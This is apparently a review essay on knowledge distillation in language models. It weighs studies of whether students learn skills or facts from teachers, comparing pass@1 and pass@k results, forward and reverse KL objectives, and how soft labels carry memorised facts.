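The best evidence in the paper comes from problems the students could already solve. Two larger students, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, attempted each of about 17,000 problems eight times. Yu and colleagues kept only the problems that a student had solved at least seven times, which left 444 for the 8B student and 643 for the 14B student. They sampled traces for these problems repeatedly until they had about as many as in the main experiment. Training on these traces improved the students' scores on new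 problems about as much as training on 3,000 random problems did.

The students knew enough to solve these problems, so they can't have learned much from the answers themselves. They could have learned a few facts from the teacher's methods. For example, a student might solve a counting problem by listing every case, then see the teacher use a formula it didn't know. But a few hundred easy problems can't contain many such formulas. The teacher is also unlikely to have known much mathematics that the students didn't, since it had only 4 billion parameters and they had 8 and 14 billion.

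The teacher's small size makes it more plausible that the data contained no new knowledge, but it also limits how far the conclusion applies. Yu and colleagues did not test a teacher with hundreds of billions of parameters, which may contain a great deal of knowledge that its student lacks.

They also trained two students on science questions and tested them on mathematics. The students averaged 27.2% and 44.6%, slightly higher than the 26.5% and 42.8% they averaged when trained on mathematics instead. Facts about chemistry or biology help little with competition geometry, so the students must have learned something that applies to both subjects. This supports the first part of the claim well, although a better answer format would also carry over from science to mathematics.

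### How much of the gain was format?

The base models in these experiments often failed to give a usable answer. GPQA is a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing would give 25%. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 14.4% and Qwen3-4B-Base scored 16.2%. Any training that taught them to finish with a clearly marked answer would have raised their scores.

Yu and colleagues' main results are averages over single attempts, so they can't show whether a student can solve more problems. They also report pass@16 in their appendix. The table compares the two measures for students trained on correct traces with the standard loss.

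| Student | One attempt, before → after | 16 attempts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 → 26.5 | 50.5 → 57.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 → 42.8 | 62.8 → 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 → 39.2 | 56.3 → 68.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 → 29.2 | 49.3 → 60.7 |

Before training, the smallest student could already solve half of the problems within 16 attempts. Training raised its single-attempt success rate by almost three times as much as its success rate within 16 attempts, so much of what it learned was to produce solutions already within its reach more often. Llama's gain, by contrast, was about the same on both measures. It had already received instruction training and probably had less to learn about format.

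Students trained on wrong answers also improved on pass@16, by 5.6 to 10.9 points. But 16 attempts are too few to show whether a student can now solve problems it had no chance of solving before.

### The reasoning-only student

In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) asked why models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improve in both "accuracy" (pass@1) and "capability" (pass@k, usually with k = 256). They noted that R1's answers probably contained new mathematical knowledge as well as new reasoning patterns.

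Kim and colleagues ran an experiment intended to teach a student model reasoning patterns without new knowledge. The student, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, made 256 attempts at each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, and they discarded the problems it never solved. A stronger model, QwQ-32B, then answered each remaining problem eight times, and they trained the student on up to four of its correct answers to each. They argue that this should introduce no new knowledge, because the student could already solve every problem in the set.

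This reasoning-only student scored 68% on 500 MATH test problems, compared with 60% for its base model, but the base model matched or overtook it when both had more attempts. On the 2025 AIME, by contrast, DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size solved 70.0% of the problems within 256 attempts, while the base model solved 56.7% and did no better with 512 attempts. A 3-billion-parameter student showed the same pattern.

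The reasoning-only student also got worse at some of the hardest problems. Of 18 test problems that the base model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts, the reasoning-only student never solved 7 and DeepSeek's model never solved 2. Chance may explain part of this drop. An unchanged model that solves a problem once in every 256 attempts on average still has a 37% chance of failing all of the next 256.

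Kim and colleagues concluded that distillation "improves capability only when it introduces new knowledge". Their experiment doesn't support such a general conclusion, mainly because their filter removed very little. The base model solved 97.2% of the training problems at least once, so they discarded only about 210 of the 7,500. The reasoning-only training set was almost the same as the unfiltered one. They did not train a second student on all 7,500 problems, which would have shown whether the filter made any difference.

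The filter was also lenient. It kept a problem even if the student had solved it only once in 256 attempts, perhaps by luck, and the teacher's solution to such a problem could easily contain mathematics the student didn't know. Yu and colleagues required seven successes in eight attempts, which is far stricter.

DeepSeek's model had a different and much larger teacher than the reasoning-only student. It also trained on 800,000 examples, compared with at most about 29,000 for the student, and its examples covered many more subjects. Any of these differences could explain why it solved a wider range of problems (21 instead of 17 on the AIME).

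In *RLVR vs. Distillation*, a later version of the paper, Kim and colleagues present the idea as a conjecture. They now say only that distillation does not always improve capability, which their results do support.

### A teacher with no extra knowledge

Another experiment in Kim and colleagues' paper comes closer to excluding new knowledge. It used the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model and a version of it that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on MATH problems. During that training, the model learned only from its own attempts and from whether each final answer was correct, so it had almost no way to learn new theorems.

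Kim and colleagues then trained the base model on correct answers from each of these two models.

| Whose answers the base model trained on | Training problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0 | 62.6 |
| Its own | 74.7 | 63.4 |
| The reinforcement-learned version's | 80.5 | 74.2 |

Training the base model on its own correct answers mostly helped it with problems it had already seen. Training it on the stronger version's answers raised its score on new problems by 11.6 points, almost to the stronger version's 74.8%. The two models had the same pretraining and nearly the same knowledge, so the improvement probably came from how the stronger version laid out its solutions. Those solutions were no longer than the base model's and contained fewer words such as "wait", so the base model hadn't simply learned to write more or to show more signs of reflection.

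This student also did better than the reasoning-only student, which scored 68% even though its teacher, QwQ-32B, was far stronger. A small student may have trouble learning from long traces. The reasoning-only student learned little from its teacher, which may partly explain why it failed to widen its range.

### Does distillation widen what a student can solve?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* found that models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given a few attempts at each problem, but fewer when given many. In contrast, the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B outperformed its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by a wide margin at every number of attempts tested. The paper concluded that distillation can give a student new reasoning patterns that let it solve problems its base model could not.

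Kim and colleagues got much the same result with the 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family but attributed it to new knowledge. Pass@k can't show which explanation is right, because it measures how many problems a model can solve, not why it can solve them.

Lucky guesses probably don't explain the base models' scores at large k. The researchers read the traces for school mathematics problems that a base model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of 25 such problems, at least one trace reached the answer by sound reasoning. The researchers did not report the same check for the distilled model.

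Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. They tested eight student-teacher pairs. All eight students improved when given a single attempt, but results with many attempts were mixed. The table shows the share of problems solved with the largest number of attempts, which was 1,024 for mathematics and factual questions and 128 or 512 for programming.

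| Subject | Student | Teacher | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base-GRPO | 73.3 | 65.4 |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 87.5 | 83.5 |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | JustRL-DS-1.5B | 87.5 | 85.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| Programming | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 52.3 | 59.5 |
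| Programming | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Code | 52.3 | 70.1 |
| Facts | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B-RL-RAR | 29.1 | 38.0 |
| Facts | Qwen3-1.7B | SESA-8B-search | 29.1 | 37.6 |

In three of the four mathematics pairs, the original model overtook the distilled one as the number of attempts increased. The reversal was largest for Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 2024 AIME, where distillation raised the score by 7.8 points with one attempt but lowered it by 16.7 points, or five problems out of 30, with 1,024 attempts. In programming, the gain from distillation grew with the number of attempts, rising on one test from 2.3 points with one attempt to 18.8 with 512.

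These results are consistent with the finding about DeepSeek's distilled model. Two of the three students that declined had already been distilled from R1, so Ge and colleagues were measuring the effect of further training on models whose range had probably already grown. The method also matters, because a student fine-tuned on a teacher's text sees complete solutions that it might never have written, while on-policy distillation gives it guidance only on its own attempts.

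The mathematics teachers were all trained with reinforcement learning, which can narrow a model's range, and their students may have inherited the narrower range. But that can't be the whole explanation, because one of the programming teachers was also trained with reinforcement learning, and its student made the largest gain in the table.

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) found a similar pattern in small students trained on-policy. Distillation raised a 600-million-parameter student's single-attempt score from 5.5% to 26.2%, but its score with 48 attempts rose only from 39.9% to 47.4%. Before distillation, the student would have needed about 11 attempts to reach 26.2%.

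### Why one score can rise while the other falls

On any one problem, a higher chance of success in one attempt always means a higher chance in many, so the two measures can move in opposite directions only when averaged over several problems. Kim and colleagues give an example with three problems. One model solves them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.003, and another solves each with probability 0.5. In one attempt, the first model averages 60% and the second 50%. In 256 attempts, the second model is almost certain to solve all three problems, while the first has only a 54% chance of solving the last one, so it averages 85%.

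Ge and colleagues express this as a weight. If a student's chance of solving a problem is p, a small change in p changes the chance of solving it at least once in K attempts by about K(1 − p)ᴷ⁻¹ times as much. With 10 attempts, the weight is 1.3 for a problem with p = 0.2 and 8.3 for one with p = 0.02. A student that improves a lot on fairly easy problems and gets slightly worse on hard ones can therefore have a higher pass@1 but a lower pass@10.

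This can happen even when the teacher is better at every problem. Ge and colleagues constructed a case with two problems, each with one correct answer and two wrong ones.

| | Student before | Teacher | Student after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem 1 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.306 |
| Chance of solving problem 2 | 0.00100 | 0.00200 | 0.00097 |
| Average in one attempt | 15.05% | – | 15.33% |
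| Average in 1,024 attempts | 82.1% | – | 81.4% |

On the second problem, the student gives one wrong answer 90% of the time and the other wrong answer 10%. The teacher gives the first even more often and almost never gives the second. The training loss, reverse KL, weights each answer by how often the student gives it, so the rare correct answer has almost no influence on the update. Training mainly shifts probability from the second wrong answer to the first, and the correct answer also becomes slightly less likely.

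If training continued until the student matched the teacher exactly, the student would improve at any number of attempts. The loss of range comes from stopping short of that point. It also occurs with methods other than the reverse KL. Ge and colleagues tried four on the same pair of mathematics models, including one based on the forward KL, and several lowered pass@1,024.

One of their examples shows how distillation can raise pass@1 on a problem the student could already solve. The problem asks how many digits 8⁵ × 5¹⁰ × 15⁵ has. The student solved it in 221 of 1,024 attempts before distillation and in 893 afterwards. In the two solutions that Ge and colleagues compare, both versions of the student factor the number as 2¹⁵ × 3⁵ × 5¹⁵. The original student then uses logarithms, while the distilled one rewrites the number as 243 × 10¹⁵ and counts the digits, which is less error-prone.

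### What remains of the dispute

Most of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from comparing results for single attempts with results for many attempts. Yu and colleagues found that students improve in single attempts even when their training data contain little new knowledge, and Kim and colleagues found the same with their reasoning-only student. In both studies that tested R1 students, they solved more problems than their base models even when both were given many attempts. Whether other students also improve on their base models over many attempts depends on the subject, the starting model and the training method.

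Studies still disagree about whether a student needs new knowledge to solve problems that were out of its reach. It may not always, because a student that makes fewer mistakes per step can seem to have gained a new capability without learning any new facts. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the student gets each one right 70% of the time. It will solve the whole problem in about 1 attempt out of 1,250, so it will probably fail all of 256 attempts. If it learns to check its work and gets each step right 90% of the time, it will solve the problem in about 1 attempt out of 8.

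Yu and colleagues' pass@16 scores provide some evidence that more than knowledge is involved. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the correct traces with the standard loss, its pass@16 rose from 62.8% to 69.6%. With the simpler loss and the same traces, it was 62.5%, although the student did slightly better in single attempts. Qwen2.5-7B also had a pass@16 about 7 points lower with the simpler loss, while the other two students did about equally well with both. The traces contained the same facts under both losses, so the training objective alone can affect how many problems a student can solve within 16 attempts.

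Ge and colleagues' results on factual questions are harder to interpret. The students had to answer from memory, and distillation raised their scores by about one point with a single attempt but by almost nine points with 1,024 attempts. They may have learned new facts, become better at recalling facts they already stored, or begun to guess from a wider range of plausible names and dates. With 1,024 attempts at a short answer, guessing could account for a good part of the larger gain.

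A direct test would train the same student on the same number of traces from the same teacher and vary only whether the traces contain facts the student lacks. None of these studies ran such a test, which is difficult to do with ordinary mathematics problems because researchers can't be sure which facts a pretrained student already has.

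## Experiments that give the teacher separate facts and skills

Researchers can invent facts to be sure that they are new to the student. They can teach the invented facts to one copy of a model and a new skill to another, use each copy as a teacher, and see what the student learns. Tang and Yang did this in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*. Their students learned the skill well and the facts badly, as expected from the claim about distillation. But the main cause of this difference was the training objective, which is not the one used in ordinary training on written answers.

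### Random tables and bracketed expressions

Each fact in this experiment is a table of 100 random digits, one for each pair of digits from 0 to 9. Tang and Yang made 25 tables and gave each its own symbol. To apply a table to two four-digit numbers, the model looks up the pair of digits in each position, from left to right. Table 1 turns 1234 and 5678 into 8495, because its entry for 1 and 5 is 8, for 2 and 6 is 4, and so on. The prompt never includes the table, so the model must have memorized it.

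The skill is combining several tables in the right order. The notation a ∘₁ b means applying table 1 to the numbers a and b. In a chain, such as ((a ∘₁ b) ∘₂ c) ∘₃ d, each step uses the previous result. In a tree, such as (a ∘₁ b) ∘₃ (c ∘₂ d), the model has to work out two branches separately and then go back for the earlier result. The chains and trees in the main tests all had seven steps, and the models wrote out every step before the final answer.

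To make the starting students, Tang and Yang fine-tuned four open models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on single questions and chains from 20 of the tables. They held back the other five tables and all the trees. They then made three teachers from each starting student by training it further, and used an unchanged copy as a control. The table gives the range of scores across the four models.

| Teacher | Extra training | Questions on the five new tables (%) | Unseen trees (%) |
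|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 0–0.1 | 0.2–1.8 |
| Facts | The five new tables | 100 | 0.1–0.6 |
| Skill | Trees that use the 20 familiar tables | 0 | 97.8–100 |
| Both | New tables and trees | 100 | 98.9–100 |

"Unseen" here refers to the arrangement of the brackets. Seven steps can be bracketed in 429 ways, and Tang and Yang kept 128 of them out of all training for both teachers and students. Every teacher was the same size as its student, so the student had enough capacity to learn anything its teacher had learned.

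### On-policy distillation and the two directions of KL

The main experiment used on-policy distillation, so the student wrote the answers. At each position, the teacher received the prompt and the student's tokens so far, and gave its probabilities for the next token. In off-policy training, the student learns from text the teacher wrote. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, compares this to watching a chess grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is more like having a coach grade each of the beginner's moves. The student can therefore learn what to do after a mistake the teacher would never have made.

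Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, which requires a measure of the distance between them. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions. If q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and p(v) is the student's, then at one position

forward KL = Σᵥ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)]

reverse KL = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it is large when a token is likely under the teacher but very unlikely under the student. Reverse KL uses the student's probability as the weight, so it is large in the opposite case.

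Suppose the teacher gives "check" and "try" a probability of 0.5 each, and the student always writes "check". The reverse KL is log 2, or about 0.69, but the forward KL is infinite because the student gives "try" no probability. Forward KL therefore pushes a student to cover all of the teacher's options, while reverse KL lets it use just one. Reverse KL is the standard choice for on-policy distillation, and Tang and Yang used it in their main experiment.

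### How much of the skill and the facts came across

Each student trained on 20,000 prompts for three epochs. The facts teacher's students trained on chains that included the new tables, and the skill teacher's students trained on trees that used only familiar tables. The scores below are averages over the four models.

| Teacher and test | One attempt (%) | Within 32 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
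| Skill teacher, unseen trees | 79.10 | 88.11 |
| Facts teacher, single questions on new tables | 13.12 | 15.74 |
| Facts teacher, chains of new tables | 0.54 | 2.58 |

Students of the control teacher scored 0.72% on unseen trees and 0.03% on single questions about new tables.

The result for trees is strong evidence for the first part of the claim, that students learn reusable methods. The students solved problems with arrangements of brackets they had never practised, using only tables they already knew. Distillation also did more than make them produce existing solutions more often, since Qwen3-4B had solved only 1.45% of a similar set of trees within 32 attempts before distillation.

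The skill may not have been new to these models. Their pretraining data almost certainly included brackets in ordinary arithmetic and program code. Tang and Yang then fine-tuned them on chains alone, which may have taught them to work from left to right regardless of brackets. One student that had learned all the tables it needed did this, treating a tree as if it were a chain. Distillation from the skill teacher may therefore have restored an ability that the fine-tuning had suppressed.

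The score of 13.12% on new tables probably understates what the students learned about them. An answer counts as correct only if all four digits are right, so guessing would succeed once in 10,000 attempts. A student that looks up each digit correctly 60% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole answer right 13% of the time (0.6⁴). The true share of correct digits would be lower if the students knew some entries much better than others. Still, in the example that Tang and Yang print, the student got three of the four digits right, writing 0135 instead of 8135. The low score on chains is little further evidence of how well the students knew the tables, because a chain of seven new tables takes 28 correct lookups.

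The four models in the average also varied widely. Gemma-2-2B reached 32.95% and Qwen3-4B 10.95%, which leaves an average of about 4% for the other two.

The students learned little of the new tables, and neither too few exposures nor too little capacity can explain why. The prompts contained an average of 2.8 steps with a new table, and each step takes four lookups, so each of the 500 new entries came up about 1,300 times during training. That is more than the 1,000 exposures at which Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per parameter, and the five tables together hold only about 1,660 bits.

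### Changing the direction

Tang and Yang then separately varied the direction of the KL divergence and whether the student or the teacher wrote the text, in both Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B. The table shows the scores on single questions about the new tables.

| Objective and text | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, student's text | 10.95 | 32.95 |
| Forward KL, student's text | 54.10 | 94.10 |
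| Forward KL, teacher's text | 54.05 | 93.00 |

Switching to forward KL multiplied the scores by about five and three. Who wrote the text made almost no difference.

The direction of the KL divergence hardly mattered for learning the skill. When Qwen3-4B trained on its own text, it solved 76.8% of unseen trees with reverse KL and 76.4% with forward KL. Training on the student's own text helped more than training on the teacher's. Tang and Yang measured the probability that each student gave to a complete correct solution, a finer measure than the share of correct answers. For Qwen3-4B with reverse KL, this probability was typically about 19% after training on the teacher's text and 29% after training on the student's own text. With forward KL, it was about 23% and 45%. The share of correct final answers was also higher with the student's own text in three of the four comparisons.

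A student can also do well on both the new tables and the unseen trees. With ToDi, a method that mixes the two directions in different proportions for each token, Qwen3-4B scored 64.3% on the tables and 86.4% on the trees, better than with either direction alone. A mixture based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats teacher and student symmetrically, gave much lower scores of 9.1% on the tables and 70.6% on the trees.

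The paper's title is therefore too broad. On-policy distillation taught Gemma-2-2B almost all of the new knowledge once Tang and Yang replaced reverse KL with forward KL. They ran every experiment with a single random seed, so small differences are unreliable, but the rise from 33% to 94% is large.

### Why reverse KL is slow to teach a fact

A model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, one for each token. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as a logit rises. Training moves the logit in the opposite direction, so a large negative gradient means a strong push upwards. He and colleagues derive the gradients for both directions. Leaving out a temperature setting, the gradient on the logit of token v is

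forward KL: p(v) − q(v)

reverse KL: p(v) × (log [p(v) / q(v)] − R)

where R is the reverse KL at that position.

Suppose there are only two tokens, and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.99. The student hasn't learned the fact and gives that token 0.001. Under forward KL, the gradient is 0.001 − 0.99 = −0.989. Under reverse KL, log(0.001/0.99) is −6.90, and R is 0.001 × (−6.90) + 0.999 × log(0.999/0.01), or 4.59. The gradient is 0.001 × (−6.90 − 4.59) = −0.0115, which is 86 times weaker than under forward KL. The next table shows the same calculation for students that give the right token a higher probability.

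| Student's probability for the right token | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.989 | −0.0115 |
| 0.01 | −0.98 | −0.091 |
| 0.1 | −0.89 | −0.61 |
| 0.5 | −0.49 | −1.15 |

Reverse KL gives a weak push to a token with a very low probability under the student and a strong push to one with a moderate probability. This fits the claim about distillation fairly well. A student that sometimes checks its work already gives a fair probability to the tokens that begin a check, so reverse KL quickly makes them more likely. A surname that the student has never connected with the question may start with a probability of one in a million, so reverse KL gives it only a weak push.

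In the two-token example, the gradient nearly disappears, but the penalty for leaving out the right token is still large, at 4.59 compared with 6.78 for forward KL. This differs slightly from Tang and Yang's explanation of the failure, which is that a student incurs almost no penalty for leaving out that token.

Even the gradient doesn't fully explain the results with tables. A student with no idea which digit comes next might give each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, and the two gradients would then be fairly close, at −0.89 and −0.61. Tang and Yang report that where students still disagreed with the facts teacher, they were spreading their probability over several digits, so they had not ruled out the right one. Perhaps they started out confident in wrong digits taken from familiar tables. The experiment clearly shows that the direction matters for facts, but the reason is still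 partly unclear for digits.

### Written answers amount to forward KL

Most developers fine-tune students on written answers and never compute a KL divergence. But splitting the logarithm in the definition of forward KL gives

forward KL = − Σᵥ q(v) log p(v) + Σᵥ q(v) log q(v)

The second sum depends only on the teacher, so training the student can't change it. The first sum is the loss for training on full probabilities, and it equals the average fine-tuning loss over tokens drawn from the teacher. Over many sampled answers, fine-tuning therefore minimises forward KL plus a constant.

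When developers discard wrong answers, they bring the student closer only to what the teacher writes when it is right. If they collect just one or two answers per question, the student also sees a very rough sample of the teacher's probabilities. Neither practice turns forward KL into reverse KL, so the failure to pass on facts doesn't necessarily carry over to training on written answers.

Tang and Yang taught the facts teachers the new tables by ordinary fine-tuning on written examples, and all four scored 100%, which shows that written text can teach these models arbitrary facts. This isn't a fair comparison with distillation as a method, because the fine-tuning used a learning rate 33 times higher.

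The same is true of facts in ordinary language. Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026), in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on 1,125 invented facts, each written as a question and answer in eight phrasings. The model then answered nearly all of them correctly in phrasings it hadn't seen. When they instead trained the model on-policy with a copy of itself as the teacher, forward KL again taught far more facts than reverse KL. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, also taught a model recent facts by on-policy self-distillation. Their result is compatible with Tang and Yang's because forward KL worked best for them in practice.

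If students learn few facts from written reasoning traces, this is likely because each fact appears rarely in a typical set of traces, not because of the objective.

### Changes in the students' parameters

Tang and Yang also compared how the two kinds of distillation changed the parameters of three of the students. They treated each change as a direction in parameter space and calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Changes from the facts teacher and those from the skill teacher had a similarity of only 0.004 to 0.046. Changes from the skill teacher under forward and reverse KL had a similarity of 0.64 to 0.82, which shows that the method can detect similar changes.

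The low figure means that learning the tables barely helped with the trees, and vice versa, which the test scores also show. It doesn't mean that the model stores facts and skills separately, because two unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

In Qwen3-4B the changes fell in different layers too. The facts teacher mostly changed the last quarter of the network, peaking in the final layer, while the skill teacher mostly changed the first half, peaking in layers 3 and 11. Tang and Yang link this to earlier layers moving intermediate results around and later ones producing particular tokens. Their appendix complicates this a little, since it lists a third peak for the skill in layer 34, right next to the output. Tang and Yang report the breakdown by layer for only one model.

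### Recent facts and competition mathematics

Tang and Yang repeated the test with real questions because people rarely use language models for tasks like recalling random digits. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base after some general instruction training. For facts, they collected 809 questions about information that became public in 2026, after the model's training data ended. For reasoning, they held out 201 competition problems. They fine-tuned one teacher on the answers to the factual questions and another on worked solutions to mathematics problems, then distilled each into the student on-policy with reverse KL.

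| Model | Facts from 2026 (%) | Competition mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 11.25 | 17.41 |
| Facts teacher | 84.55 | 13.93 |
| Mathematics teacher | 12.24 | 43.78 |
| Student of the facts teacher | 9.64 | 19.40 |
| Student of the mathematics teacher | 10.75 | 23.88 |

The negative result for facts is convincing because the student practised on the same 809 questions used in the test, with a teacher that could answer 85% of them, and still went from 91 correct answers to 78. The facts teacher had started from the same model as the student and learned most of the answers from written text. Tang and Yang don't report a run with forward KL on these questions. Such a run would have shown whether the direction of the KL matters as much for real facts as it does for tables.

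The gain in mathematics is much less certain. The rise from 17.41% to 23.88% is 13 more problems out of 201, and a score on a test this size has a standard error of almost 3 percentage points. The student also closed only a quarter of the gap to its teacher. The strongest reason for doubt is that the student trained by the facts teacher solved 4 more problems than before, although that teacher was worse at mathematics than the student had been. Some of the 13 may be due to chance or a general effect of the extra training too. The experiment with trees is far better evidence that reverse KL teaches reasoning.

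### The same teacher at two stages of training

He and colleagues studied how the amount of text a student has already trained on affects distillation. Their work bears on the third part of the claim, that students gain few facts from a teacher because pretraining already included those facts. The student was a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, an open model family. In one set of runs, it started from random parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. In the other, it had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and went through mid-training on another 60 billion. The mix of text was the same in both sets, but the learning rate differed.

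The teachers didn't write any text in this study. The student read ordinary documents, and its loss combined the usual loss on the actual next token with the KL divergence from a teacher's probabilities:

L = (1 − α) × next-token loss + α × KL

With α = 0 this is ordinary training, and with α = 1 the student learns only from the teacher. He and colleagues tried several values in between, both directions of KL divergence, and three instruction-tuned teachers of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

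For students trained from scratch, a moderate amount of forward KL improved both reasoning and factual recall over ordinary training. Larger amounts lowered recall, especially with reverse KL. In mid-training, distillation still improved reasoning, but no setting matched ordinary training on recall. The table shows average scores in mid-training with the 7-billion-parameter teacher and α = 0.5. The last row shows a method that He and colleagues designed in response.

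| Mid-training objective | Reasoning | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| None (student before mid-training) | 10.5 | 27.2 |
| Next token only | 26.1 | 30.3 |
| With forward KL | 36.1 | 29.0 |
| With reverse KL | 38.8 | 28.5 |
| Switching between the two losses | 44.7 | 29.3 |

The distilled students still gained some factual recall, but less than they would have from the text alone. With forward KL, they gained 1.8 points, compared with 3.1 points from ordinary training. The differences are small, but He and colleagues found the same pattern in another model family, SmolLM2, using a 360-million-parameter student.

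### Teacher entropy and the facts that remain

He and colleagues explain the change by how sure the teacher is of each token. They measure this with entropy:

H = − Σᵥ q(v) log q(v)

A teacher's entropy is 0.06 when it gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, and 2.3 when it spreads its probability evenly over ten tokens. The teachers had lower entropy on mathematics and instruction-following examples than on general text such as web pages and Wikipedia. Within every kind of text, they were also right more often where their entropy was low.

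He and colleagues then sorted factual questions into fifths by the teacher's entropy at the first token of the answer, and checked whether the student's top prediction for that token was correct. After 4 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining, it was correct for 67% of questions in the lowest-entropy fifth and only 5% in the highest-entropy fifth. The facts the student still lacked were mostly ones the teacher was also unsure of, perhaps because they are rare in both models' training text.

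A teacher like this gives the student little help. In ordinary training, the push on the correct token is 1 − p, where p is the student's probability for it. Under forward KL, the push is q − p, where q is the teacher's probability. If the student gives the correct token 0.02 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the push is 0.98 in ordinary training and 0.03 under forward KL. An equal mix of the two gives about half the ordinary push, which is what He and colleagues measured for the questions with the highest entropy. The teacher can even do harm. If the student has already reached 0.30 and the teacher is still at 0.05, forward KL pushes the correct token's probability back down.

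This obstacle is separate from the weak gradient of reverse KL, and it applies to written answers too. A teacher that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.05 will write it about once in 20 attempts, and the student would also learn from the wrong answers unless someone filtered them out.

These results support a modified form of the third part of the claim. A teacher helps an untrained student with both facts and reasoning, but the help with facts disappears once the student has been trained on a lot of text. This happens because the student had already learned the facts the teacher could have taught it, and the teacher was little help with the facts it still lacked.

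### Switching between the teacher and the text

The method in the last row of the table, Switch Distillation, follows from this analysis. In each batch, the student learns from the teacher, using reverse KL, on the 20% of tokens where the teacher's entropy is lowest, and from the actual text on the rest. With the 7-billion-parameter teacher, this method had the highest reasoning score of any method, and its recall was only one point lower than with ordinary training. With the 13-billion-parameter teacher, the scores were 42.1 and 29.3.

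The advantage remained after He and colleagues put all the mid-trained models through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, without further distillation. The model from Switch Distillation averaged 50.6 on reasoning and 28.2 on factual recall, compared with 38.5 and 27.5 for the model from ordinary mid-training.

Part of the gain comes from choosing the right tokens. When He and colleagues picked the 20% at random, reasoning scores fell by 6.5 points. Another part comes from giving the selected tokens extra weight. The method gives both groups of tokens the same total weight, so each token in the selected 20% has four times the influence of a token in the other 80%. Without that extra weight, reasoning scores fell by 5.4 points and recall rose by 1 point.

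In one variation, which bears on the difference between probabilities and written text, they replaced the teacher's full probabilities on the selected tokens with its single most likely token. Recall rose by 1.3 points, to slightly above its level under ordinary training, and reasoning fell by 6.4 points. The probabilities a teacher gives to alternative tokens thus seem to help a student with reasoning more than with facts, at least on tokens where the teacher is confident.

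### Memorised facts in soft labels

A teacher's full probabilities, called soft labels, can still contain facts, including facts about examples the student never sees. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to memorise 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each randomly assigned one of 1,000 classes. They then trained a student of the same kind on the teacher's soft labels for some of the sequences and tested it on the others.

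| Share of the sequences the student saw | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |

Guessing would give 0.1%. No rule connects the sequences to their classes, so the students could only have got this information from the teacher's probabilities for other sequences.

A simpler model shows how this is possible. The teacher multiplies 1,600 input numbers by 1,600 weights, adds up the results and answers yes if the total is positive. It can memorise random yes-or-no labels for about 3,000 examples. From a label, the student learns only the sign of the total, but the exact total gives it an equation in the 1,600 weights. With the totals for 1,600 examples, the student can solve for all the weights, copy the teacher exactly and recover the labels of the other 1,400. Behrens and Zdeborová confirmed in experiments that recovery becomes nearly perfect at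 about this point.

The effect depends heavily on temperature, the number the logits are divided by before they are converted into probabilities. With logits of 10, 5 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005, so the label contains little information beyond which option is most likely. A temperature of 10 gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and the differences between the less likely options now affect the training. Behrens and Zdeborová used a temperature of 20 for GPT-2, and He et al. used a temperature of 2.

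In another experiment, students learned the facts their teacher had memorised but not the reasoning behind them. The task was addition modulo 113, in which the sums start again from 0 after 112. Behrens and Zdeborová stopped training a small teacher when it had memorised 3,830 sums but had barely begun to learn the rule. With a temperature of 10 and enough examples, its students got all of the memorised sums right, including those they hadn't seen, but did no better than the teacher on new sums. With a temperature of 0.1, which leaves little more than the correct answers, some students later learned the rule on their own. A teacher that has only memorised facts can therefore pass them on to a student while keeping it from learning the rule.

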